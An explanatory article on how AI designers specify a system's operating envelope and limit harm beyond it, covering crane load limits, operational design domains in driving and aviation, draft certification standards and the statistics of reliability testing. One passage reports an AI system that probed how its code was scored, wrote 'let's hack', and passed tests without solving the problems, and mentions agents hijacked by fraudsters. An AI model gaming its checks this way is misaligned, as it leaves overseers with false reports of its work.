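# Professional standards for AI designers: specifying a system's operating envelope and limiting harm beyond it

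## The two duties and why AI makes them hard to meet

Professional standards for AI designers are the rules that govern, or could govern, how people design AI systems. They range from a professional body's code of conduct to national law. The systems range from a drone or a driverless car to a chatbot that millions of people use for whatever they like. Designers have two recurring duties. They should state accurately the conditions and limits within which a system will work, and build the system to keep harm small when it goes past those limits.

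The stated conditions, tasks and limits make up the system's operating envelope. The equivalent for an aircraft is its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. Engineers in other fields have had both duties for decades, and the construction crane is perhaps the clearest example.

### A crane's rated load

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates cranes on building sites. OSHA's *Definitions* (2012) describes rated capacity as the "maximum working load permitted by the manufacturer under specified working conditions". Those conditions include the crane's configuration, its boom length and how far out the load hangs, so the manufacturer supplies a chart rather than a single number. OSHA's *Operation* requires the chart to be in the cab at all times. If the chart exists only on a screen and the screen fails, the operator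 must stop or shut down safely until the figures are available again. A competent person must allow for wind, ice and snow, and nobody may run the crane above its rated capacity.

An accurate chart does little good when someone misjudges the weight of a load. Many cranes therefore have a rated capacity limiter, which senses the overturning moment, the load multiplied by its radius. Five tonnes hanging ten metres out give 50 tonne-metres, and at twenty metres they give 100. When the crane reaches its rated capacity, the limiter cuts power to movements that would make things worse, such as hoisting or extending the boom, but typically leaves power to those that relieve the load, such as lowering it. OSHA still forbids operators to use such devices as a substitute for their own judgement.

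The limiter works because a sensor can measure the quantity that makes a crane dangerous, and some movement of the crane will usually reduce the danger. AI designers often have neither a measurable quantity that tracks the danger nor an action that will usually reduce it.

### Hazard, risk and overshoot

A few terms from safety engineering are needed first. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm to health, life, assets or the environment. Risk adds how likely the hazard is and how bad the result would be, and Khlaaf scores it as a product:

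risk = probability × severity

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, treats risk more loosely as some function of the two. It counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the level society tolerates. That level depends on the context, so the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use.

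The formula also shows why neither duty can replace the other. Designers can gather evidence about probability inside the envelope but have little or none outside it, where they can still limit severity. A delivery drone so light and slow that a crash would bruise someone rather than kill them is safer in untested weather, however likely a crash is. The textbook chapter *Safety* says that reliable parts are usually not enough, since accidents also come from wrong assumptions and from operating a system beyond its specified scenario. Engineers can also build safe systems from unreliable components.

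Meeting the specification is not enough either. Khlaaf gives the example of a system requirement that a driverless car get into the correct lane for a turn. A car could satisfy this requirement while forcing other road users to brake. The matching safety requirement forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

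Overshoot means going past the stated limits. In control engineering, the word has the narrower meaning of an output running past its target value, as when a room keeps warming past the set temperature after the thermostat has switched the heater off. With an AI system, the conditions around it, its actions or its abilities may go past a limit.

The most familiar way for a system to leave its operating envelope is a change in conditions. A self-driving car built for clear weather may meet fog on a motorway, for example, even though nothing in the car has broken. Other changes can be much harder to notice. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that learn from one university hospital's patients and then make more errors at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural people. Road-vehicle engineers already have a standard for such problems, ISO 21448, which covers vehicles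 that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities.

Actions matter most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as software, accounts and files. An agent may do something nobody authorised even when its surroundings are exactly what the designers expected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) points out that users can now hand agents control of a browser or a whole computer, often with broad access to private storage or email, and that fraudsters can hijack them. It also cites an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. The limit in such cases is a permission, so sensors that measure the system's surroundings, such as thermometers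 or rain sensors, can't detect that the system has crossed it.

An AI system can also turn out more capable than its designers forecast. This is a failure even though the product is better than promised, because designers choose safeguards to match the abilities they expect. A crane manufacturer does not have to consider whether a crane will have unrelated abilities. With AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Casper and Mindermann report that new hacking-related abilities abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

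These cases can overlap. A model with unforeseen skill at finding software flaws may use it to bypass a permission limit, so that both its abilities and its actions exceed what the designers stated. The distinction is still useful because the cases need different remedies. A rain sensor, for example, can't restrict what an agent with too many passwords is able to access.

### Why learned behaviour resists specification

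A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data, where conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Suppose a designer wants a model that recognises pedestrians. The designer collects n images, x₁ to xₙ, with their correct labels, y₁ to yₙ. The designer also chooses a network f with a large set of adjustable numbers, θ, and a loss function that scores each mistake. A training algorithm then alters θ, which may contain billions of numbers, so as to make the average loss small:

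average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The designer chooses everything in that expression except the final value of θ, which determines what the model does with a new image. Khlaaf writes that the design of such a model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn".

This prevents engineers from checking safety-critical software in the usual way. They normally write a functional specification for each component, trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and test that code. A trained network has no line of code for "stop for pedestrians" that an inspector could check. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledges the difficulty in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which notes that conventional aviation methods assume a designer who "can explain every aspect of the system design". A separate research plan for the FAA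 concludes that tracing low-level requirements is not appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies.

According to the National Academies, training data takes the place of the written specification, and such a specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible camera image paired with every possible laser scan. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs. This assumption sometimes fails. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background. The model would have learned this wrong rule even if every photograph had been labeled correctly.

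In narrow applications, designers can make some progress by marking off the region that their examples cover and calling that the envelope. But an image consists of so many separate values that, measured pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other, so "covered" has no obvious meaning. Many projects also reuse data that someone gathered for another purpose. And the internals of a large network are too hard to interpret for an engineer to find the gaps by inspecting them.

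AI error rates also make these duties hard to meet. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a long-standing image-recognition test on which that rate counts as excellent, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because misreading one photograph is a much smaller event than the failure of a subsystem, but the committee thinks the gap is so wide that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it. If that is right, meeting the duty to limit harm requires designers to assume mistakes will happen and design the rest of the system around them.

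Regulators license human pilots after training and tests, even though nobody can write a line-by-line specification of a pilot. The FAA rejects, on safety grounds, the argument that software should be treated the same way. Even when software takes over a task that a person could do, its modes and malfunctions differ from a person's, and a crew that expects human errors will look for the wrong ones. A licence test also relies on what examiners know about people in general. They have no comparable knowledge about a new network, so they learn less from a pass.

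General-purpose models make all of this harder because they can perform many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and analysing images, whereas a pedestrian detector has one. Khlaaf argues that without a defined envelope, the risks of such models are intractable to evaluate because there are too many applications to consider. The proposed solution is to assess each intended use separately, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no approval process for "generic" vehicles. This seems right for a hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes, but it helps less with an assistant sold to the public, because its users decide what to use it for after the designers have finished.

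Developers of public assistants have begun to publish written specifications or "constitutions" that describe how a model should behave. Casper and Mindermann call this an emerging best practice but acknowledge that the envelope's boundary is hard to draw. The same laboratory protocol can help a vaccine researcher or someone building a weapon. A user can also break a harmful task into harmless steps, so that the whole sequence falls outside the envelope even though no single request does.

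### Code, standard, law and contract

For aircraft, the FAA assigns these duties to the designer. As automation takes over a human operator's tasks, responsibility shifts to the person who designed the automation, and never to the AI itself. The developer must also consider the range of operating conditions the system will meet over its whole life. For software agents, Casper and Mindermann describe responsibility as spread across model developers, the firms that deploy agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects. Both descriptions are probably accurate for their industries, because an aircraft has an identifiable designer who must satisfy a regulator before it flies, while an agent assembled from four suppliers' parts often has no one in that position.

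Four instruments can impose a duty on whoever is responsible, and people often mix them up.

A professional code binds individual members of a professional body. A member who breaks it may face discipline or expulsion, and expulsion can end a career where the profession requires a licence. These penalties don't apply to people who never joined. The University of Oxford, in a summary of research on AI codes of ethics, observes that many instances of AI may have no professional body because the field is so diverse, though many people in the field belong to engineering bodies such as the IEEE. General statements of principle may have little effect on people who choose to ignore them.

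A technical standard is an agreed document on how to specify, build or test a product or process. On its own it binds only the organisations that choose to follow it, and one that falls short loses its certificate or its right to claim conformity. A standard gains force when a law or a contract adopts it. That happened with cranes. In 1971 the US government took existing federal safety rules into OSHA's own, and the crane section, as OSHA recounts, relied heavily on voluntary industry standards. It required crawler, truck and locomotive cranes to meet ANSI B30.5-1968, an industry document on their design, testing and operation. From then on, an employer who ignored the document was breaking the law. (OSHA calls its regulations "standards" too, which does not help.)

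Law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. Depending on the statute, a breach can lead to a fine, an order to withdraw the product or a prosecution, and courts can award damages to people who were hurt. For AI, law has been the least developed of the four. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few regulatory regimes starting to make some practices legal requirements.

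A contract can cover details that no legislature has considered. Structure magazine's *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering* describes a hypothetical engineer whose services agreement contains a section headed "Computational Methods and Limitations", so that the client learns about the machine learning and its limitations from the proposal stage onward. Such a section makes the system's operating envelope part of the signed contract. But a contract binds only the parties who sign it, and the usual remedies for breach are damages or termination. A pedestrian who later walks beneath the structure is not a party and generally has to rely on the law.

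Designers must do much the same work whichever instrument applies. They first write down the envelope, which in driving and aviation takes the form of an operational design domain, a formal specification of operating conditions. They estimate how reliably the system will perform inside the envelope, build a monitor to detect when the system has left it, and provide a simpler fallback that can take over in time. For software agents, they also need to limit what the agent may access or change and enforce those limits. For models that may turn out more capable than forecast, they need to decide in advance how to respond. They then have to prove to a regulator or a customer that the system complies, and prove it again as the system changes after release. The remaining question is how far each designer should be personally accountable for the result, through a professional code, a licence or a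 court.

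## Writing down the operating envelope

An operating envelope starts with a statement of what the system is for. For a hypothetical drone that inspects road bridges, the statement might say that it flies itself along a planned route beside the bridge and photographs the structure so that an engineer can look for cracks, while a remote pilot watches from the ground. The drone wasn't designed for other jobs, such as carrying parcels or searching for missing walkers, and a customer who uses it for them can't rely on any of the limits that follow.

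The designers then list the conditions that affect how well the drone does its job, and set a limit for each:

| Condition | Limit | How the crew or the drone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | No more than 10 m/s, gusts included | Wind meter on the ground |
| Visibility | At least 1,000 m | A landmark at a known distance |
| Light | Daylight | Clock and sunset tables |
| Speed | No more than 8 m/s | Satellite positioning |
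| Height | No more than 60 m above the ground | Laser rangefinder |
| Distance from people | At least 30 m | Cordon and the remote pilot's view |

In the last two steps, the designers record which of these conditions depend on each other and use the drone's limits to work out limits for the learned component. Here that component is an image-recognition model that spots cables and girders so that the drone can keep clear of them. In practice, designers go through the whole sequence several times, because working out a limit for the model often shows that the drone's limit was wrong.

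### The operational design domain in driving

Car engineers have the most practice at writing down an operating envelope. In J3016, its classification of driving automation, the engineering society SAE International defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the set of conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to work. These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

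The levels of automation in J3016 depend on the operational design domain (ODD). At level 3 the car drives itself within its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 the car also handles its own fallback, still only within its ODD. Level 5 has no such restriction. A car that can cross a whole city and one that can only park itself in one garage can both be level 4, so the level means little to a buyer without the ODD.

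J3016 does not specify how to write down an ODD. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does so in standard 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which sorts operating conditions into three categories. Scenery covers fixed features such as junctions, lane markings and traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard divides each category into more specific attributes, and developers may add their own.

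The rules for reading an entry matter more than the headings. A broad entry includes everything beneath it. A developer who lists rain without qualification has claimed that the car can drive through a cloudburst, so a car that can handle only light rain needs an entry such as "below 2.5 mm per hour". Likewise, listing a port includes everything inside it except what the developer explicitly excludes. Developers must also give an objective measurement for every attribute, and they can add a time element, such as allowing heavy rain for up to two minutes.

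ISO separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where somebody wants to use the system. Suppose a council wants to inspect a bridge over a gorge where gusts often reach 14 m/s, but the drone's ODD ends at 10 m/s. The designers could build a stronger drone, or the council could wait for calm days, but nobody should edit the ODD to suit the bridge. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD will cover everything that happens at a real site, so it calls for an objective boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

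### Limits that depend on each other

Every limit in the drone's table could be right on its own and the table as a whole still wrong. The drone's camera faces forward, so flying ahead hardly blurs the picture, but gusts rock the drone and sweep its view sideways. Suppose that in a 10 m/s wind the view sweeps across a nearby cable at 0.5 m/s, and in a 1 m/s breeze at 0.05 m/s. Suppose also that the camera needs an exposure of 1 millisecond in bright sun and 20 milliseconds under the bridge deck on a dull afternoon. The cable then smears across the image by a simple product:

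smear = sideways speed × exposure time

Strong wind in bright sun gives 0.5 mm of smear, a light breeze in dim light gives 1 mm, and strong wind in dim light gives 10 mm. If the model begins to miss thin cables once the smear passes 5 mm, the drone can handle either strong wind or dim light, but not both at once. The table permits the combination, because 10 m/s is within the wind limit and a dull afternoon is still daylight.

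A conditional limit fixes this. If the sweep rises in proportion to the wind, a 5 m/s wind and a 20-millisecond exposure give a sweep of exactly 5 mm. The designers could keep the 10 m/s limit for exposures up to 10 milliseconds, lower it to 5 m/s for exposures between 10 and 20 milliseconds, and forbid flight if the camera needs a longer exposure. ISO gives a similar example of a car that may drive at 70 km/h on a dry day and 40 km/h in rain.

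Finding these dependencies is harder than writing them down. Six conditions make 15 pairs, which a team can discuss in an afternoon, but a hundred conditions make 4,950, and some dangers arise only when three conditions coincide. Weather adds to the difficulty because its elements vary together in complicated ways. Designers probably have to start from the physics of how the system fails, as with the smear, and look for products and sums in which two tolerable values combine into an intolerable one.

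### From the whole system to its learned part

The wind limit can't be used to specify inputs for the drone's image model, which receives only pixels. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for two specifications. Its machine learning guidance (second issue, March 2024) uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system must work. It reserves "operational design domain" for the learned component, which is the model plus the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. These terms can confuse people who move between industries, because EASA's operational domain is roughly what car engineers call an operational design domain.

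Aviation engineers have always recorded operating conditions for the aircraft. EASA adds a second specification because those records lack the detail developers need to collect training data. For a camera, the extra parameters might be brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Developers should trace each parameter back to a system-level condition where one exists, as smear in an image traces back to wind and light.

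The two sets of limits can differ. If the model performs badly in part of the operational domain, its developers can give it a narrower range, but another part of the system must then cover the rest. In rare cases, the model's range can be wider. For a drone that flies only when visibility is at least 1,000 m, the designers might include training photographs taken in 800 m visibility because these harder pictures improve the model's performance near the limit. EASA then wants experts in both the model and the surrounding system to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

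EASA sets these objectives without prescribing a method. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose one and try it on an experimental system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. Existing systems of this type look up their advice in tables too large for certified aircraft computers to store easily, so researchers compress the tables into neural networks. One network advises on climbing and descending, and another on turning.

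The researchers first described who would use the system and how. They then wrote the operational domain as a table, which includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots, and climb and descent rates up to 5,000 feet per minute. Next they divided the system into functions and identified which ones the networks perform. They wrote an operational design domain (ODD) for each network only after these steps.

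The climbing network uses the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes. The researchers could calculate the range of that difference from limits they had already set. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet per minute while the other descends at the same rate, their relative altitude changes by 10,000 feet per minute. The network covers encounters up to 60 seconds ahead, so the relative altitude ranges from −10,000 to +10,000 feet.

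Werner and colleagues judged that they fully met 72.2% of the EASA requirements they considered and partly met the rest. Comparing their ODD with an earlier one is more informative. They count 16 parameters in theirs, while a research consortium's ODD for a similar system had six. One addition is the type of aircraft. Without it, a developer could fill the training data with helicopters, which manoeuvre differently, and still comply with the specification.

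They acknowledge that their table can't express conditional limits, only the full range of each parameter, so it would allow the drone's combination of strong wind and dim light. The format comes from ISO's standard, which does provide for conditional statements.

### Missing conditions and limits that nobody can measure

Leaving a condition out of an envelope amounts to claiming that it has no effect on the system. In the scheme that Werner and colleagues use, a reader may assume this about any unlisted attribute. The drone's table omits air temperature, but lithium batteries deliver less energy in the cold. A drone that comfortably completes its route in June may therefore run short of power over a river in January, even with all six listed conditions inside their limits.

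An omission like this is hard to catch later. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, explain why with a learned component that operates during take-off. Its specification has two parameters. Speed runs from Mach 0 to 0.4, where Mach 1 is the speed of sound, and altitude runs from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The designers have too little data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the model itself to altitudes of zero and above. The surrounding software has to catch the rest and send it elsewhere. The categories below describe the data that could then reach the model:

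| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | A corner that can't occur in use | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the limits | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
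| Inlier | A bad reading that a data error has moved inside | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Apparently inside, but different because of an unlisted condition | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

The last row is the dangerous one. Air temperature changes the relation between an aircraft's speed and its Mach number, and neither listed parameter captures it. The model therefore receives an ordinary-looking input and gives an answer that suits a different situation. A monitor can't be relied on to detect this, because the listed parameters it checks are all in range. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if the designers had known to measure temperature, they would have put it in the specification. A check on the model's outputs will sometimes catch the error, if the answer is extreme enough. Otherwise the defence is careful work on the specification at the start, helped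 by studying outliers from real flights.

Outliers can also show that a limit was set in the wrong place. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to include them, the limit should have been nearer Mach 0.5, and the first sign of the mistake may be repeated "abnormal" readings from normal flights.

Other envelopes contain the right condition in a form that nobody can check. The daylight limit relies on the time of sunset, which doesn't show how dark it is under a bridge deck. A limit on exposure time would be better, and the camera already records it. The wind limit is also hard to check from the ground, where a meter may read 6 m/s while the air between two piers gusts at 11 m/s. The designers should either measure the wind at the drone, perhaps from how far it tilts to hold its position, or set a lower limit for the ground reading.

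Published specifications have the same problem. The operational domain in the collision-avoidance study excludes "adverse conditions" in the weather without giving a number or unit, so a pilot in light icing couldn't tell whether the system still applied. The operational design domain for each network also lists the pilot's reaction time as exactly zero seconds, an assumption taken from earlier work. Read literally, this excludes every human pilot. The simplification matters because two aircraft converging at 10,000 feet per minute lose more than 800 feet of separation in five seconds.

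### The draft aviation standard

Kaakai co-chairs the joint committee that is turning these ideas into an industry standard, which the European body EUROCAE will publish as ED-324 and SAE International as ARP6983. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In early December 2026 the standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* gives 31 December as the target date.

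The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Aviation grades components from A to E by how bad a failure could be, and the draft excludes levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It also leaves out information security and human factors. A separate document on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, is due in mid-2027. The drone's image model would probably fall within the first issue's scope, but a chatbot would not, because developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning.

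Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA finds the draft too concerned with the development process and not enough with the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to prove measurable properties of the model, and the ODD is central to these. The FAA classes a model's output as intended behaviour when the input lies inside the ODD and as unintended when it lies outside. Separate measures of precision and expected error cover errors inside the ODD. Under this approach, a badly drawn ODD misleads the customer and also causes the regulator to misclassify the model's outputs.

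EASA's proposed third issue (2026) extends to more autonomous systems, adding reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. The consultation on it closed in August.

### Deriving an envelope from recorded data

Experts sometimes can't say where a system's limits lie, especially when conditions interact in complicated ways. An older system may have years of operating records but no written envelope. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to derive an envelope from such records.

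Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point, with a score of 1 at the point itself that fades towards 0 with distance. For any new condition x, the method combines the scores α₁ to α_N from all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two anchors each give a condition a score of 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Several nearby records therefore support a condition more strongly than one does. Anchors with close neighbours also reach further than isolated ones, so a single stray reading can't raise the scores across a large region.

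A condition belongs to the envelope if its combined score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers hold back some valid records and choose a value that wrongly excludes no more than a stated share of them, such as 10%. If they also have examples of conditions that must stay outside the envelope, the algorithm shrinks the reach of the nearest anchors until those examples score close to zero.

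The researchers tested this on the two collision-avoidance networks because they knew the correct envelope for each and could check the results. They used 622,110 anchor points for the climbing network and 385,925 for the turning network, with a million test points for each. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the envelope belonged there. If it had accepted every point, only 79% would have belonged there for climbing and 74% for turning. But the records didn't cover large parts of the true envelope, so the method recovered only about 59% to 63% of it for climbing and 46% to 66% for turning, depending on the threshold.

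When the method errs, it usually rejects good conditions rather than admitting bad ones, which is the safer mistake. A convex hull, a simpler technique, tends to make the opposite mistake because it stretches a tight skin around all the data and includes any hole in the middle. When the researchers removed a region from the climbing data, the hull still admitted 54.7% of test points from that region. Their own method admitted 4.2%, and 0.55% once they had labelled the region as forbidden.

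Neither technique can show whether a condition is safe. Christensen and colleagues warn that the result reflects "where operational data are dense, not which operating conditions are safe". If the drone's crews regularly fly in 12 m/s gusts and have so far avoided accidents, the envelope derived from their records will extend to 12 m/s. The researchers recommend the method as a supplement to expert judgement, which seems right. It would be most useful for showing experts where actual practice differs from their written limits.

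A team working from data may also draw the envelope around the system's successes. Suppose the drone makes 50 test flights and misses a cable on four of them, all in winds above 8 m/s. The team lowers the wind limit to 8 m/s and reports that the drone has never missed a cable inside its envelope. Lowering the limit may well be right, and in its guidance, EASA expects developers to adjust the model's ranges as they learn how it performs. But the perfect record is not evidence that the new limit is good, because the team chose the limit to exclude the failures, and almost any scatter of failures leaves some region without one. Only new flights, including some close to 8 m/s, can show whether the new limit is good.

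A dated version history is an easy way to protect against this. If the designers write down the envelope before each round of tests and record every later change with its reason, an outsider can see whether each result came before or after the boundary was set.

### Envelopes for general-purpose models

The systems described so far each have one job. Khlaaf would extend the ODD to general-purpose models one use at a time. For example, a hospital might want a language model to summarise patient notes. The model's envelope could define the task as summarising an adult outpatient's notes before an appointment, and limit the inputs to typed English notes of up to 30 pages. The only user would be a doctor with the full record open on the same screen. The model would have no power to change the record or order a drug, and the envelope would exclude advice on doses.

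The hospital can then work through its hazards one at a time. One is a summary that leaves out a serious drug allergy. The harm is an allergic reaction to a prescription, which can kill, so the severity is high. To estimate the probability, suppose the hospital produces 40,000 summaries a year and one patient in ten has such an allergy. If the model omits it once in 500 times, and the doctor fails to notice one omission in 20, then the number of omissions that get past both is:

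40,000 × 1/10 × 1/500 × 1/20 = 0.4 per year

If the doctor no longer has the full record open and so catches none of the omissions, the figure rises to 8 a year with the same model. The hospital might respond by copying allergies directly from the database to the top of every summary, so that including them never depends on the model.

Only one of the four terms in that calculation, the 1 in 500, describes the model. The other three describe the hospital's workload, patients and doctors. Without a specified use, nobody can say how many patients have allergies or whether a doctor is checking. A developer could still measure how often the model omits facts in general, but that would supply only one of the four terms. This dependence on use is the best reason to accept Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft, which authorities certify one design at a time.

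Aviation authorities also certify engines separately from the aircraft that carry them, which complicates the comparison. An engine maker proves the engine's limits once, and each aircraft maker then shows that the engine suits its aircraft. Similarly, the developer of a general-purpose model could publish tested limits, such as the languages and document lengths the model handles reliably, and the hospital could base its own assessment on them. But an engine has one function, and a short list of quantities describes it. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, so the hospital would have to repeat much of the testing on its own notes.

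The operating envelope of a public assistant is even harder to write down, because nobody can list its uses in advance. People ask it about tax, chest pain and broken boilers. Assessing uses one by one leaves every unassessed use outside the envelope. Buyers in risky fields then have a clear rule against deploying a model for a task that nobody has assessed.

For a public assistant, the rule alone is too lenient. A developer could assess ten uses, declare all others out of bounds, and go on selling the product to customers who mostly use it for things that were never assessed. ISO distinguishes the design domain from the target domain, which for a public assistant is whatever its users actually ask. The developer knows roughly what that is from usage records. Where the target domain is larger than the design domain, ISO expects measures to reduce the risk in the gap. For an assistant, these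 could include refusing some requests, directing a user with chest pain to emergency services, or withholding tools that could turn a bad answer into a harmful action. A similar problem arises in law with the "intended purpose" that a manufacturer declares. Software agents need limits on their permissions as well as on their tasks.

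## Estimating how reliably the system will perform inside the envelope

An operating envelope defines where a system should work, but a customer also needs to know how often it will fail there. For the bridge-inspection drone, a complete claim might be that on routine inspections inside version 3 of the envelope, the drone will hit a cable or girder less than once per 10,000 flight hours, with 95% confidence. This claim includes a performance measure (collisions), a failure rate, a confidence level and the conditions they apply to. "99% accurate" alone omits what the designers counted, how much they tested and under what conditions.

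Accuracy per photograph is easy to calculate for the drone's image model, but it can be a misleading measure of reliability because one misread photograph does no harm. Suppose the model misses a cable in 5% of frames, and the drone hits the cable only after ten misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But if glare causes the misses, a single second of it could cause all ten. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), from a research project on approving machine learning in aviation, warns about this problem and raises the question of how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed when a model is 95% accurate, and whether the rest of the system can handle them.

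### How many hours a claim takes

If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the number of collisions in T hours follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k collisions is:

P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

For k = 0 this is just e^(−λT). The designers want to rule out a rate as high as one in 10,000 hours, so they fly until a drone that bad would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a collision:

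e^(−T/10,000) = 0.05, so T = 10,000 × ln 20 ≈ 29,957 hours

The designers need about 30,000 flight hours without a failure, three times the 10,000-hour interval between failures that they want to claim. Twenty drones flying six hours a day would take 250 days to log those hours.

If one collision occurs, the designers have to add the probabilities of zero and one. Writing m for T/10,000, they need:

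e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

The solution is m ≈ 4.74, or about 47,400 hours. The 95% describes the test, not the drone, and means that a drone exactly at the limit would pass by luck in one test programme out of twenty.

That guarantee depends on choosing the length of the test in advance. Suppose a team plans for 30,000 hours, has one collision, and then extends the test to 47,400 hours. The team has given itself two chances to pass, so a drone whose collision rate is exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time. The true confidence level is therefore about 92%, even though each calculation is correct on its own.

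Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied nearly the same formula to driverless cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet some 400 years. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

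When *Driving to Safety* was published in 2016, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. The formula still holds, but a larger fleet would finish the test sooner. If 5,000 cars drove around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, they would cover 275 million miles in three months. A fleet that large would probably be carrying passengers already, though, so the evidence would arrive after the decision to release the cars. Aviation engineers expect critical subsystems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. To demonstrate that rate, the formula requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is more than any test programme can supply.

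### What failure counting takes for granted

The Poisson calculation assumes that each hour is independent of the others, but weather lasts for days, so thirty thousand hours flown in one calm summer contain much less information than the same number spread over several years. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable case consistent with the earlier evidence. When the analysis allows some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as failure-free results accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures starts to suggest that conditions have stayed easy.

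They also show why testers should record the type of each failure. Their example is a safety monitor in a car, which can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion decisions without a failure, enough for 95% confidence in a very low failure rate, and then fails once. Restoring that confidence can take about ten trillion further successes if the analysis separates the two types of failure, but only about a thousandth as many if it lumps them together. With weaker prior evidence, no number of further successes is enough. The figures are illustrative, but they show that a log containing only "pass" and "fail" can make a cautious assessor too optimistic.

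Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant software updates. If the drone's designers retrain the image model after a collision and keep counting hours, their total mixes hours from two different systems. They should restart the count unless they can show that the old hours are still evidence about the new model.

### Covering the envelope

A drone could also complete its 30,000 hours without ever flying in strong wind and dim light together. To prevent this, testers can divide each of the six conditions in its envelope into five bands and test all 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. One two-hour flight in each would take 31,250 hours, more than the whole Poisson test, and would cover each combination only once.

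Pairwise testing takes far fewer flights, because it only requires every pair of bands to occur together in at least one flight. Each of the 15 pairs of conditions has 25 combinations of bands, so there are 375 combinations to cover. A single flight covers 15 of them, so the testers need at least 25 flights, and 25 are enough. (The testers can construct these flights by numbering the bands 0 to 4 and, for every choice of a and b from 0 to 4, setting the six conditions to b, a, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, subtracting 5 until each result is 4 or less.) But these 25 flights include only 500 of the 2,500 three-way combinations. If a danger arises only when strong wind, dim light and high speed occur together, the flights will probably miss it.

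Risk-weighted sampling puts more flights where a failure would do more harm or where performance changes quickly. Testers might fly twenty times in strong wind near the cordon and once in a light breeze over an empty valley. Scenario-based testing starts from situations, such as a gust that hits the drone as it passes a pier. Testers give each variable in the scenario a range, then choose specific values to test.

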